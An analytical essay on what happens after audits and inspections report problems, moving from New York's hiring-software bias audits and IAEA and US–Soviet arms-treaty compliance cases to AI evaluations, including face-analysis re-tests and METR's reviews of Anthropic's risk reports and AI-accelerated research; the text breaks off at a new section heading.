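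Companies made strong claims despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not seem to give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed software despite lacking demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

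The worst results may never have been published. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8, though the employer may simply have stopped using the software. A company's lawyers could reasonably advise against posting a poor result, because anyone who wants to sue could use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. That risk has probably grown since December 2025, when New York State amended its human rights law to say that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect alone (National Law Review, *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*). The amendment gives employers more reason both to fix biased software and to withhold audits that reveal the bias.

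### Auditing the agency

The state comptroller's December 2025 audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, covered the two years to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller's staff reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential problems. They concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting, according to DCI Consulting. (DCI sells such audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied, so it isn't a neutral source.)

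If all 17 problems were real and included the one the department found, the department missed 16 of 17, or 94%. But the comptroller's staff called the problems potential. If only five were real, including the one the department found, it missed four of five, or 80%. The staff may also have missed some problems, which would make the true rate higher. One audit can contain several problems, so missing 16 problems doesn't mean the department misjudged 16 companies.

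Still, the department would look competent only if nearly all the additional problems turned out to be harmless. This was also the easy part of its job, because the 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The miss rate doesn't cover employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

For those, the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. To find out why, the comptroller's staff called 311, the city's information line, with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The city's guidance also asks for the name and type of the software, which a real applicant may not know because, as Fleischer-Black notes, the law doesn't require employers to name it.

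These rates give a rough estimate of an employer's risk. If a quarter of complaints reach the department and it recognises one problem in 17, a complaint about a real breach has about a 1.5% chance of producing a finding. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 a day after that, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A 1.5% chance of that maximum amounts to an expected fine of about $8,000. The department would presumably look harder at a specific complaint than it did in its general review, so the true chance may be higher. But most breaches never lead to a complaint, and a company with embarrassing results could easily fear a lawsuit more than a fine.

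The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because it may have missed most of the problems it could have found. It blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to route complaints properly, get technical help from another city office and ask employers for demonstrations of their software. It declined to fully investigate the potential violations the comptroller's staff had found, but said it might look at some of them.

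Little public enforcement seems to have followed in the first half of 2026. In June, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk, and reported no fines. The department's extra staff and money may change this, but so far most predictions of tougher enforcement come from law firms advising employers to prepare for it.

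### Measuring an auditor's accuracy

The comptroller's staff used two methods that would work on almost any auditor. They did a repeat audit by re-examining the same 32 companies, and a planted test by calling 311 with invented complaints.

A repeat audit can estimate both auditors' detection rates if they work independently. Suppose Ann finds 20 breaches in a set of files, Ben finds 15 in the same files, and 12 are on both lists. Ben caught 12 of Ann's 20, so his detection rate is about 60%. Ann caught 12 of Ben's 15, so hers is about 80%. If Ann's 20 are 80% of the total, there are about 25 breaches. The two lists together contain 23, so both auditors missed about two.

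The estimate assumes that all the findings are correct and that every breach is equally easy to spot. Some breaches are well hidden, and both auditors tend to miss them, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate. The method also needs a decent overlap between the two auditors' lists. The department found only one problem, so comparing its list with the comptroller's can't show how many both missed.

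Planting errors lets a tester check an auditor without knowing how many real breaches exist, because the tester knows which errors were planted. For example, the city could prepare data on 2,000 invented applicants, of whom the software selects 50% of the men and 35% of the women, then add duplicate records and a mislabelled column. A competent auditor should correct the data and report that the selection rate for women is 0.70 times the rate for men.

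Planting only a few errors gives a rough measure of an auditor's detection rate. If the auditor finds 15 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. If the auditor finds 75 of 100, the range narrows to about 65–83%. The tester should also include clean files to measure false alarms.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the test will measure the wrong skill. An auditor who knows he is being tested will also behave better than usual, so the invented data would show whether he can calculate a ratio, but not whether he would report 0.70 to a client who wanted 0.85. To test his honesty, the city would have to send the data through an employer posing as an ordinary client. Repeating a random share of real audits, as the colleges did in Gujarat, tests both honesty and competence, but it costs more.

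Some checks don't need a second auditor. Someone with a spreadsheet could find every ratio above 1 and every selection rate that doesn't match the number of applicants listed beside it. Gerchick and colleagues found both types of error in published audits.

### Other states' choices

Few states have copied New York's annual bias audit. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois to use AI in employment decisions in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and employers must tell workers when they use it. The state's draft rules would require employers to give detailed notices and keep records for four years, and they cover AI that only influences or facilitates a decision. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices, but courts there may consider an employer's anti-bias testing in a lawsuit. Employers therefore have a reason to test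 even though the law does not require it, and a judge can assess the quality of the testing.

An employer can comply with New York's audit law whatever the audit finds. Illinois's approach avoids this, but someone still has to discover the discriminatory effect, and a rejected applicant rarely has the figures for the other applicants.

California is deciding who may audit before it has settled what an adequate audit is. Of its two September laws, SB 813 covers the verification organizations and AB 1405 covers the registry. New York, by contrast, specified a calculation and let almost anyone without a conflict of interest perform it. Jefferson Public Radio reports that California's governor asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit, and whether it should require developers of the most powerful systems to accept embedded evaluators.

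Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only because the law requires it. New York's random test data is an example. He and his colleagues recommend that auditors also examine the incentives inside AI companies, which would extend an audit beyond the system to the procedures around it.

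Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that other evaluators can judge the work. For hiring software, that would mean releasing anonymised data along with the ratios, so that a second auditor could recalculate them.

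## What happened after arms inspectors reported breaches

A state caught breaking an agreement may correct the breach, deny it or carry on. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, thought negotiators were neglecting what would determine its choice. He published an article called "After Detection—What?" in January 1961, when governments were arguing about how reliably instruments could detect a secret nuclear test. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article's central claim, that even very likely detection will not deter a state that expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

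Iklé listed the possible reactions to a violation in a study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured country may react politically, take military measures to restore the position it would have had without the agreement, or go further and leave the violator worse off. Iklé had little faith in world opinion, because people soon forget. He also thought restoration would be a weak deterrent, since a cheat could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". With restoration, the loss *L* in the deterrence condition is zero, so detection and response would both have to be certain.

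A stronger response to a breach deters better, but the injured country has to pay for more weapons and accept a more dangerous rivalry. Iklé doubted that governments would do this.

### What followed the IAEA's findings

The IAEA itself can punish a state only mildly. Olli Heinonen, its former head of inspections, describes the procedure in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020). Inspectors first ask the state to explain whatever looks wrong. If serious doubts remain, the director general reports to the agency's 35-nation Board of Governors. If the Board finds the state in "non-compliance", it calls on the state to correct the problem. If the state doesn't, the agency can suspend technical aid and membership privileges and ask for equipment back, but these measures would do little to deter a government that badly wants a bomb. The Board's strongest step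 is to report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts six states that the Board has reported in this way. In 2025 the Board made a new finding against one of them, Iran.

| State | Finding | Breach | What followed | Did the state correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret uranium enrichment | Inspectors with power to destroy equipment; UN sanctions already in force | Yes, after losing a war |
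| Romania | 1992 | Secret separation of a tiny amount of plutonium under the dictator Ceaușescu | A report to the Council for its information | Yes; the new government had disclosed it |
| North Korea | 1993, again in 2003 | False declaration and refusal of inspectors; later their expulsion | A deal offering aid in 1994; UN sanctions from 2006 | No; it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 |
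| Libya | 2004 | Secret enrichment and weapons work | A report to the Council for its information; removal of equipment | Yes; it had agreed to disarm before the finding |
| Iran | 2005, reported in 2006 | Years of undeclared nuclear work | UN sanctions, then the 2015 agreement | Partly |
| Syria | 2011 | An undeclared reactor | No action by the Council | No; Israel had bombed the reactor in 2007, and questions were still open when Assad fell |
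| Iran | June 2025 | Failure to explain undeclared nuclear material | Israeli and American strikes; renewed UN sanctions | No, as of late 2026 |

Iraq, Romania and Libya corrected their breaches, but none of these cases is good evidence that a finding by itself changes conduct. Iraq had just been defeated in Kuwait. Romania's revolutionary government reported its predecessor's breach. Libya announced in December 2003, about three months before the Board's finding, that it would give up its programme.

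The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* counts eight cases because it includes South Korea and Egypt, whose scientists had done undeclared experiments. The IAEA Board settled each case after a single report and never formally found non-compliance. *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* argues that both cases in effect amounted to non-compliance, so the Board's response may depend on a state's standing with its members as well as on what the state did.

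Heinonen notes that the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights, was not in force in any of these eight states at the time. The protocol may deter breaches, but a government with something to hide also has good reason not to accept it.

### Iraq after 1991

Before the 1991 war, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and missed a large weapons programme. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and surrender its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Trade sanctions would stay until it did. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) recounts that Iraq's first declaration listed 53 missiles and some chemical weapons, and denied any nuclear or biological weapons programme. By September inspectors had proved that its denial of a nuclear weapons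 programme was false.

Inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN commission for Iraq, destroyed more than 38,000 chemical munitions, supervised the destruction of nearly 700 tons of chemical agent, and had Iraq's main biological weapons plant demolished. The IAEA arranged the removal of all nuclear material that Iraq could have used in a bomb. But Iraq had secretly destroyed many other weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so when inspectors later asked about those weapons, it could not prove that they were gone.

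In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industry, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials quickly handed over new documents and admitted that Iraq had made biological weapons and had planned a "crash program" to build a nuclear bomb with reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The disclosures made inspectors more suspicious, and they searched harder.

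Disputes over access worsened from October 1997, when Iraq expelled most of the American inspectors. On 15 December 1998 the UN secretary-general forwarded two reports to the Security Council. The IAEA said it had received the cooperation it needed, but UNSCOM said Iraq's restrictions had prevented any progress. The next day the United States and Britain began 70 hours of air strikes. Inspectors had just left, and Iraq did not let them back for almost four years.

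In November 2002, as the United States threatened to invade, the Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" and inspectors returned. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages. Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, still had questions about nerve agent, anthrax and missing bombs, while the IAEA reported no sign of renewed nuclear work. Inspectors also found that Iraq had developed two types of missile that exceeded the range limit. Iraq began destroying one type, the al-Samoud 2, under their supervision, and had scrapped about 70 when the United States invaded in March 2003.

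American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons, though it kept some seed stocks. The investigators found that Saddam had intended to rebuild once sanctions were lifted.

It is hard to say what made Iraq destroy its weapons in 1991, because defeat, sanctions and inspections all came within months of each other. The causes are easier to separate in later events. Kamel's defection changed what Iraq expected inspectors to learn without changing the sanctions or the military threat, and Iraq corrected its declarations within days. This is good evidence that fear of being found out could by itself change at least what Iraq admitted.

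Sanctions probably did more than inspections to stop Iraq from rebuilding. No inspectors were in the country from December 1998 to November 2002, yet Iraq did not recreate its stockpiles. It did, however, develop illegal missiles.

Force had mixed effects. The strikes of 1998 gave Iraq a reason to keep inspectors out, and Koch and colleagues call them counterproductive. The threat of invasion in 2002 got inspectors back in and led to the destruction of missiles. The invasion removed almost no banned weapons, because hardly any were left. Iraq's main remaining breach was its failure to account for old weapons, and the American and British governments wrongly assumed that Iraq still had the weapons inspectors could not account for.

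Iraq also had less and less reason to correct that breach. In November 1997 President Clinton said that sanctions would last as long as Saddam did, although the Council's resolution had promised to lift the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq disarmed. If Saddam believed Clinton, he had little to gain by helping inspectors.

### Iran from 2002 to late 2026

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was hiding two nuclear plants, according to The Iran Primer's *Iran and the IAEA*. The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in February 2006, according to JNS's *In first since 2005 IAEA declares Iran in nuclear noncompliance*.

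US intelligence and the IAEA believe that Iran halted a coordinated weapons programme in 2003, though some experiments continued, according to TVC News' *International Atomic Energy Agency board says Iran in breach of obligations*. The Board's finding came two years later, so it cannot have caused the halt. American intelligence agencies later attributed the halt to the exposure of Iran's secret work and the pressure that followed. But the United States had also just overthrown the government of neighbouring Iraq, which could also explain the halt, and the dates don't show which explanation is right.

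The Security Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions between 2006 and 2010, but Iran kept adding centrifuges. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and American financial sanctions made the oil harder to sell elsewhere. In 2013 Iranians elected a president who had promised to end the country's isolation. Under the agreement of July 2015, Iran removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, gave up about 98% of its enriched uranium and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions.

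Supporters of sanctions can fairly say that the economic damage brought Iran to an agreement. However, the agreement let Iran keep some enrichment, which the Security Council had demanded it suspend. Sanctions had failed to stop enrichment completely, but combined with this concession and the prospect of relief, they led to a large reduction.

Later events are stronger evidence that sanctions relief mattered. The United States left the agreement in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year, then began to exceed them in mid-2019. Heavy sanctions did not get Iran to return to the limits, presumably in part because it had already seen that compliance did not guarantee relief.

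Inspectors detected traces of uranium at places that Iran had never declared. From June 2020 the IAEA's Board passed several resolutions asking Iran to cooperate, but none contained a formal finding of non-compliance, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance, as reported in Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025). Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel attacked Iran that morning.

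The Board's finding probably did not cause the attack, because Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said he had ordered preparations for it in November 2024. The finding may still have made the attack easier to defend abroad. The United States joined the attack nine days after it began. In late August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had lifted, and the sanctions came back into force a month later.

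A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no work since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. That is the best evidence that force achieved something, but it covers only known sites. The agency does not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant declared in June 2025, or what has happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

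Inspectors have visited the Bushehr power station, but not the bombed sites. On 15 November a deputy foreign minister said those sites would stay closed until Iran's conditions were met and the war had ended permanently. He suspected that the agency wanted to measure how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not that is its purpose, an accurate damage report would help anyone planning another strike.

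Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). He is partly right, since inspectors were still working at Iran's declared plants when the bombing began, but Iran had already failed for years to explain the uranium traces.

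### A radar and a missile

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had no board to judge them, so each decided for itself whether the other had broken a treaty. Two American accusations had very different outcomes.

In July 1983, American intelligence discovered the Krasnoyarsk radar, which broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it was too far from the border. Former Soviet officials told later writers that they had expected the radar to be discovered. A legal site in the far north would have meant expensive building on permafrost, and they assumed that Washington would treat the breach as a technicality. If so, the case illustrates Iklé's argument well, because deterrence failed when detection was practically certain but the Soviet government did not expect a serious response.

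The Soviet Union first claimed that the radar was for tracking satellites. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain. He also offered to strip out the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty, and in 1988 he proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The United States rejected all of these offers and insisted on demolition. Gorbachev agreed without conditions in September 1989, and by early 1993 demolition had reduced the larger building from 19 storeys to five.

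The American government imposed few penalties. In 1986 President Reagan stopped observing the limits of the unratified SALT II treaty in response to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he called compliance with old agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but he signed the INF Treaty nine months later. The United States continued to say, however, that it could not conclude START while the radar stood.

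Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to this steady diplomatic pressure, and some to Gorbachev's desire for better relations and lower military spending. But the United States had made the same demand of two earlier Soviet leaders, and of Gorbachev for four years, without success, so a change in Soviet priorities more plausibly explains why he gave way at all. American firmness explains why he had to demolish the radar rather than strip it or put it to another use.

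In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, over a new cruise missile. Russia at first denied that the missile existed. The United States did not publicly give the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017, partly to protect its intelligence sources. Russia then acknowledged the missile but denied that it broke the limit. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign officials the missile's launch tube and said the missile could fly at most 480 kilometres, but the officials could not confirm its range by looking at the tube.

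Koch and colleagues report that the Obama administration considered economic and military responses but took none publicly. The Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies and began work on American missiles. It then withdrew from the treaty, which ended on 2 August 2019. Russia kept the 9M729, and Ukraine said in October 2025 that Russia had been firing it at Ukrainian targets.

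The US withdrawal from the treaty was the kind of restoration that Iklé had expected to be a weak deterrent. It freed the United States to build the same kind of missile, but it also released Russia from the limit it was accused of breaking. The withdrawal also had a motive besides the breach, since President Trump complained that the treaty did not bind China.

In both cases the United States demanded complete elimination and imposed few penalties, so American firmness does not explain why only one breach ended. A map was enough to show that the radar was in the wrong place, while proof of the missile's range lay in secret American data. The radar was also unfinished, whereas the missile was a working weapon. Gorbachev wanted Western goodwill, but Russia had just annexed Crimea and was already under sanctions for it. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.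 The comparison does weaken Koch and colleagues' conclusion that bilateral agreements are generally easier to enforce than multilateral ones. The radar was their only success and their only purely bilateral case, but the missile dispute was also bilateral and that breach did not end.

### Consultation or penalties

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American lawyers who had both served in government, argued in the 1990s that penalties are usually the wrong tool. In their view, states mostly sign treaties that suit them and then tend to comply. When states don't comply, the usual reasons are vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time it takes to change. The Chayeses recommended asking the state for an explanation, settling what the rule means and helping the state comply. They considered sanctions expensive, slow and hard to organise.

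The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that this record of compliance was misleading. Many treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so nobody needs penalties to enforce them. This is the selection problem applied to whole treaties. An agreement that requires a real sacrifice also makes cheating more profitable, so it needs a stronger threat. If the loss stays at the usual 4, a more demanding treaty that raises the gain from cheating from 1 to 4 raises the deterrence threshold from 0.2 to 0.5. Keeping the threshold at 0.2 would require a loss of 16.

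The minor IAEA cases fit the Chayeses' account. Romania, South Korea and Egypt explained what had happened, and the Board was satisfied without punishing anyone. But Downs and his colleagues would expect this too, because none of the three governments had much to gain from continuing its breach. These cases therefore don't show which of the two theories is right.

The serious cases give more support to Downs and his colleagues. Iraq, North Korea and Iran understood their obligations and had the means to meet them. American and Soviet delegates discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar for years in a commission the treaty had created for such questions, but did not resolve the dispute. Years of talks about the 9M729 also failed. Antonia Chayes herself accepted that some parties need more than help. In *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, written after the September 2001 attacks, she observed that a would-be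 violator "needs to be deterred" while a complier needs reassurance.

However, penalties also have a poor record. UN sanctions did not stop North Korea from testing five more bombs after its first. In 2001, Roberts found few cases of restored compliance except after a change of regime, as in Russia. Romania fits that pattern, and so does Syria's new openness about Assad's chemical weapons. Libya is the main exception, because Muammar Gaddafi gave up his own programme. He did so after years of sanctions and months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, and he could expect better relations in return, so both sides of the dispute can cite his decision as evidence.

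Enforcement also depends on who feels threatened. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian governments showed little in Iraq's. In December 1999, China, France and Russia abstained when the Security Council voted to create a new inspection body for Iraq. A violator that can wait for such divisions has less to fear from penalties that require every government's cooperation.

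All this evidence over-represents failures, as Koch and colleagues acknowledge about their own cases. A government that considered a secret programme but dropped it for fear of sanctions would not appear in the table. The record is therefore better evidence about how to end a breach than about how many breaches the threat of a penalty prevented.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to about how to end a breach. Consultation suits a government that would be content to comply, and it is also the easiest way to find out whether a government would be. If Romania had refused to answer questions about its plutonium, the Board would have learned that it had a harder case. A government that wants to continue a breach needs a reason to stop, and a penalty provides one only if complying will end the penalty. Iran had that prospect in 2015 but lost it in 2018, and Iraq lost it when Clinton tied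 sanctions to Saddam's survival.

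## What happened after AI evaluations reported problems

A government accused of breaking an arms treaty may dispute the accusation for years, whereas an AI company can retrain a model or rewrite a report within weeks, and outsiders may never learn which changes it made in response to a finding. Judging the response requires a record of five things. Suppose an auditor tells the council on 1 March that the quarry blasted late in its north pit. The council should record whether the quarry acknowledges the finding, whether it corrects the practice, how long that takes, whether anyone independent re-tests the pit, and whether late blasting recurs there or elsewhere. A quick acknowledgement takes the quarry little effort. The council learns much more from re-testing and from checking for recurrence, but both require follow-up inspections.

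### An early test with face-analysis software

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for classifying a person's sex from a photograph. They used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three products did well on lighter-skinned men and badly on darker-skinned women. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first study was published, and added two companies that it had not named.

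| Company | Named in the first study | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 | Error on everyone, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions, so this is a rare case in which someone independent re-tested the corrections. IBM had announced a nearly tenfold improvement on a similar test of its own, but Raji and Buolamwini found that its error rate on darker-skinned women had only halved.

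Face analysis may have been improving everywhere, in which case the named companies would have improved anyway. The two companies in the last rows, Amazon and Kairos, allow only a partial check of this, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have improved just as much from a worse start. But to match even IBM's fall of 17.7 percentage points, the smallest of the three, Amazon's error rate would have had to start at 49%, about the same as random guessing, and Kairos's at 40%, which is poor but possible. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that Amazon improved less than the named companies, and weaker evidence that Kairos did. With five companies, none of them chosen at random, it can't show how much of the difference came from being named.

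Amazon disputed the result, partly on the ground that the researchers had tested an old version of its software.

Raji and colleagues warned in *Saving Face* (2020) that a company can fix the task an audit measures without fixing related ones. Later tests give this worry some support. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), Dooley and colleagues tested products from Amazon, Microsoft and Google on the simpler task of finding a face in a degraded picture. The products still failed more often on people with darker skin. This shows how little the 2018 corrections covered, but not that they had stopped working, since the task was different.

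### METR's objections to a survey of 16 people

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report which concluded, among other things, that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found faults in the reasoning. Faults in an argument are harder to re-test than a fault in a product, such as the one found by the first study of face software.

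Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to rule out that it met the threshold, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant thought it met the threshold.

Five of the 16 had at first given another answer. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages, and then explained that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five had never answered the actual question, so an accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR called this a significant issue, its middle grade, meaning it created real uncertainty without overturning the conclusion.

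The question was a bigger problem than the miscount. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. Even 16 answers of "unlikely" could not have shown that the risk was very low. Anthropic also told staff in the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR doubted that employees could judge such things accurately, because its own experiments had made it sceptical of developers' reports of how AI affects their work.

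METR also objected that Anthropic assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as biology. It criticized Anthropic for treating full automation as the danger point, because AI that did all the experiments could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that it had automated a science. The report and the survey therefore needed correcting, not the model.

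METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it sent two versions of its review, one of the risk report as it stood and one of the report with two edits that METR assumed Anthropic would make. Anthropic would state that one respondent had not answered and add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. In the second version, METR dropped one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant issues and three minor ones.

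Both edits needed only a few words, while most of the remaining problems needed a better survey or a new argument. METR said it expected the edits to be made, so the problems they address count as acknowledged within about a month. They count as corrected only if the public report now contains the edits.

Anthropic's next risk report, in August, took up one of the remaining objections by directly discussing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's criticism may have prompted this, but Anthropic would have had to deal with the question anyway, because the version of its policy that took effect in July set a threshold for that speedup.

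### How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research

That threshold is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which Anthropic promises stronger precautions as its models become more capable. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more computing power or other inputs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development, and to have made its models harder to steal, by the time it reaches the threshold. These steps are expensive, which gives the company a reason to conclude that it has not reached the threshold yet.

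On 5 November METR published two documents on the question. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

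The figure depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR said the lower number may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

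METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it, though other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Staff said the gain came mostly from AI assisting people, much less from AI working alone. If so, the gap METR had identified in May was the important one, because research sped up well before anyone had fully automated it.

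The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assesses the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, so the public version misled any reader who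 concluded from it that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold.

Whether Anthropic has now crossed the line still depends partly on how its policy is worded. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks it has. The index alone can't settle the question, because its interval extends well above and below 2. Anthropic's policy compares today's rate with the fastest rate before AI contributed much, while METR's comparison period runs to October 2025. If AI was already helping a good deal by then, METR's ratio is too low for this purpose. The policy's wording is "observe or expect", so the line can be crossed before anyone measures a 2, but Anthropic itself decides what it expects.

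The public can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In May, Anthropic had held a broader power, a veto over the whole review, but had removed nothing.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, replied the same day. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group Says* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

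The second reason is serious. If METR is right that the acceleration is dangerous, publishing its causes could make the danger worse. But a government body could read the full version in confidence without competitors seeing it. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the evidence.

McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, report how it measured up to its policy, and describe new security measures. His statement was quick and fairly candid, but it is only an acknowledgement. The new security measures would be the correction to look for.

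Anthropic's position had begun to shift before METR published. Earlier that week, the company said in its S-1, the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Any of three things could explain the change from "not yet". Anthropic presumably knew METR's conclusions by then, its lawyers had a strong reason to be careful because investors can sue over a misleading S-1, and there had been three more months of progress since July's models.

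### After the break-in at Hugging Face

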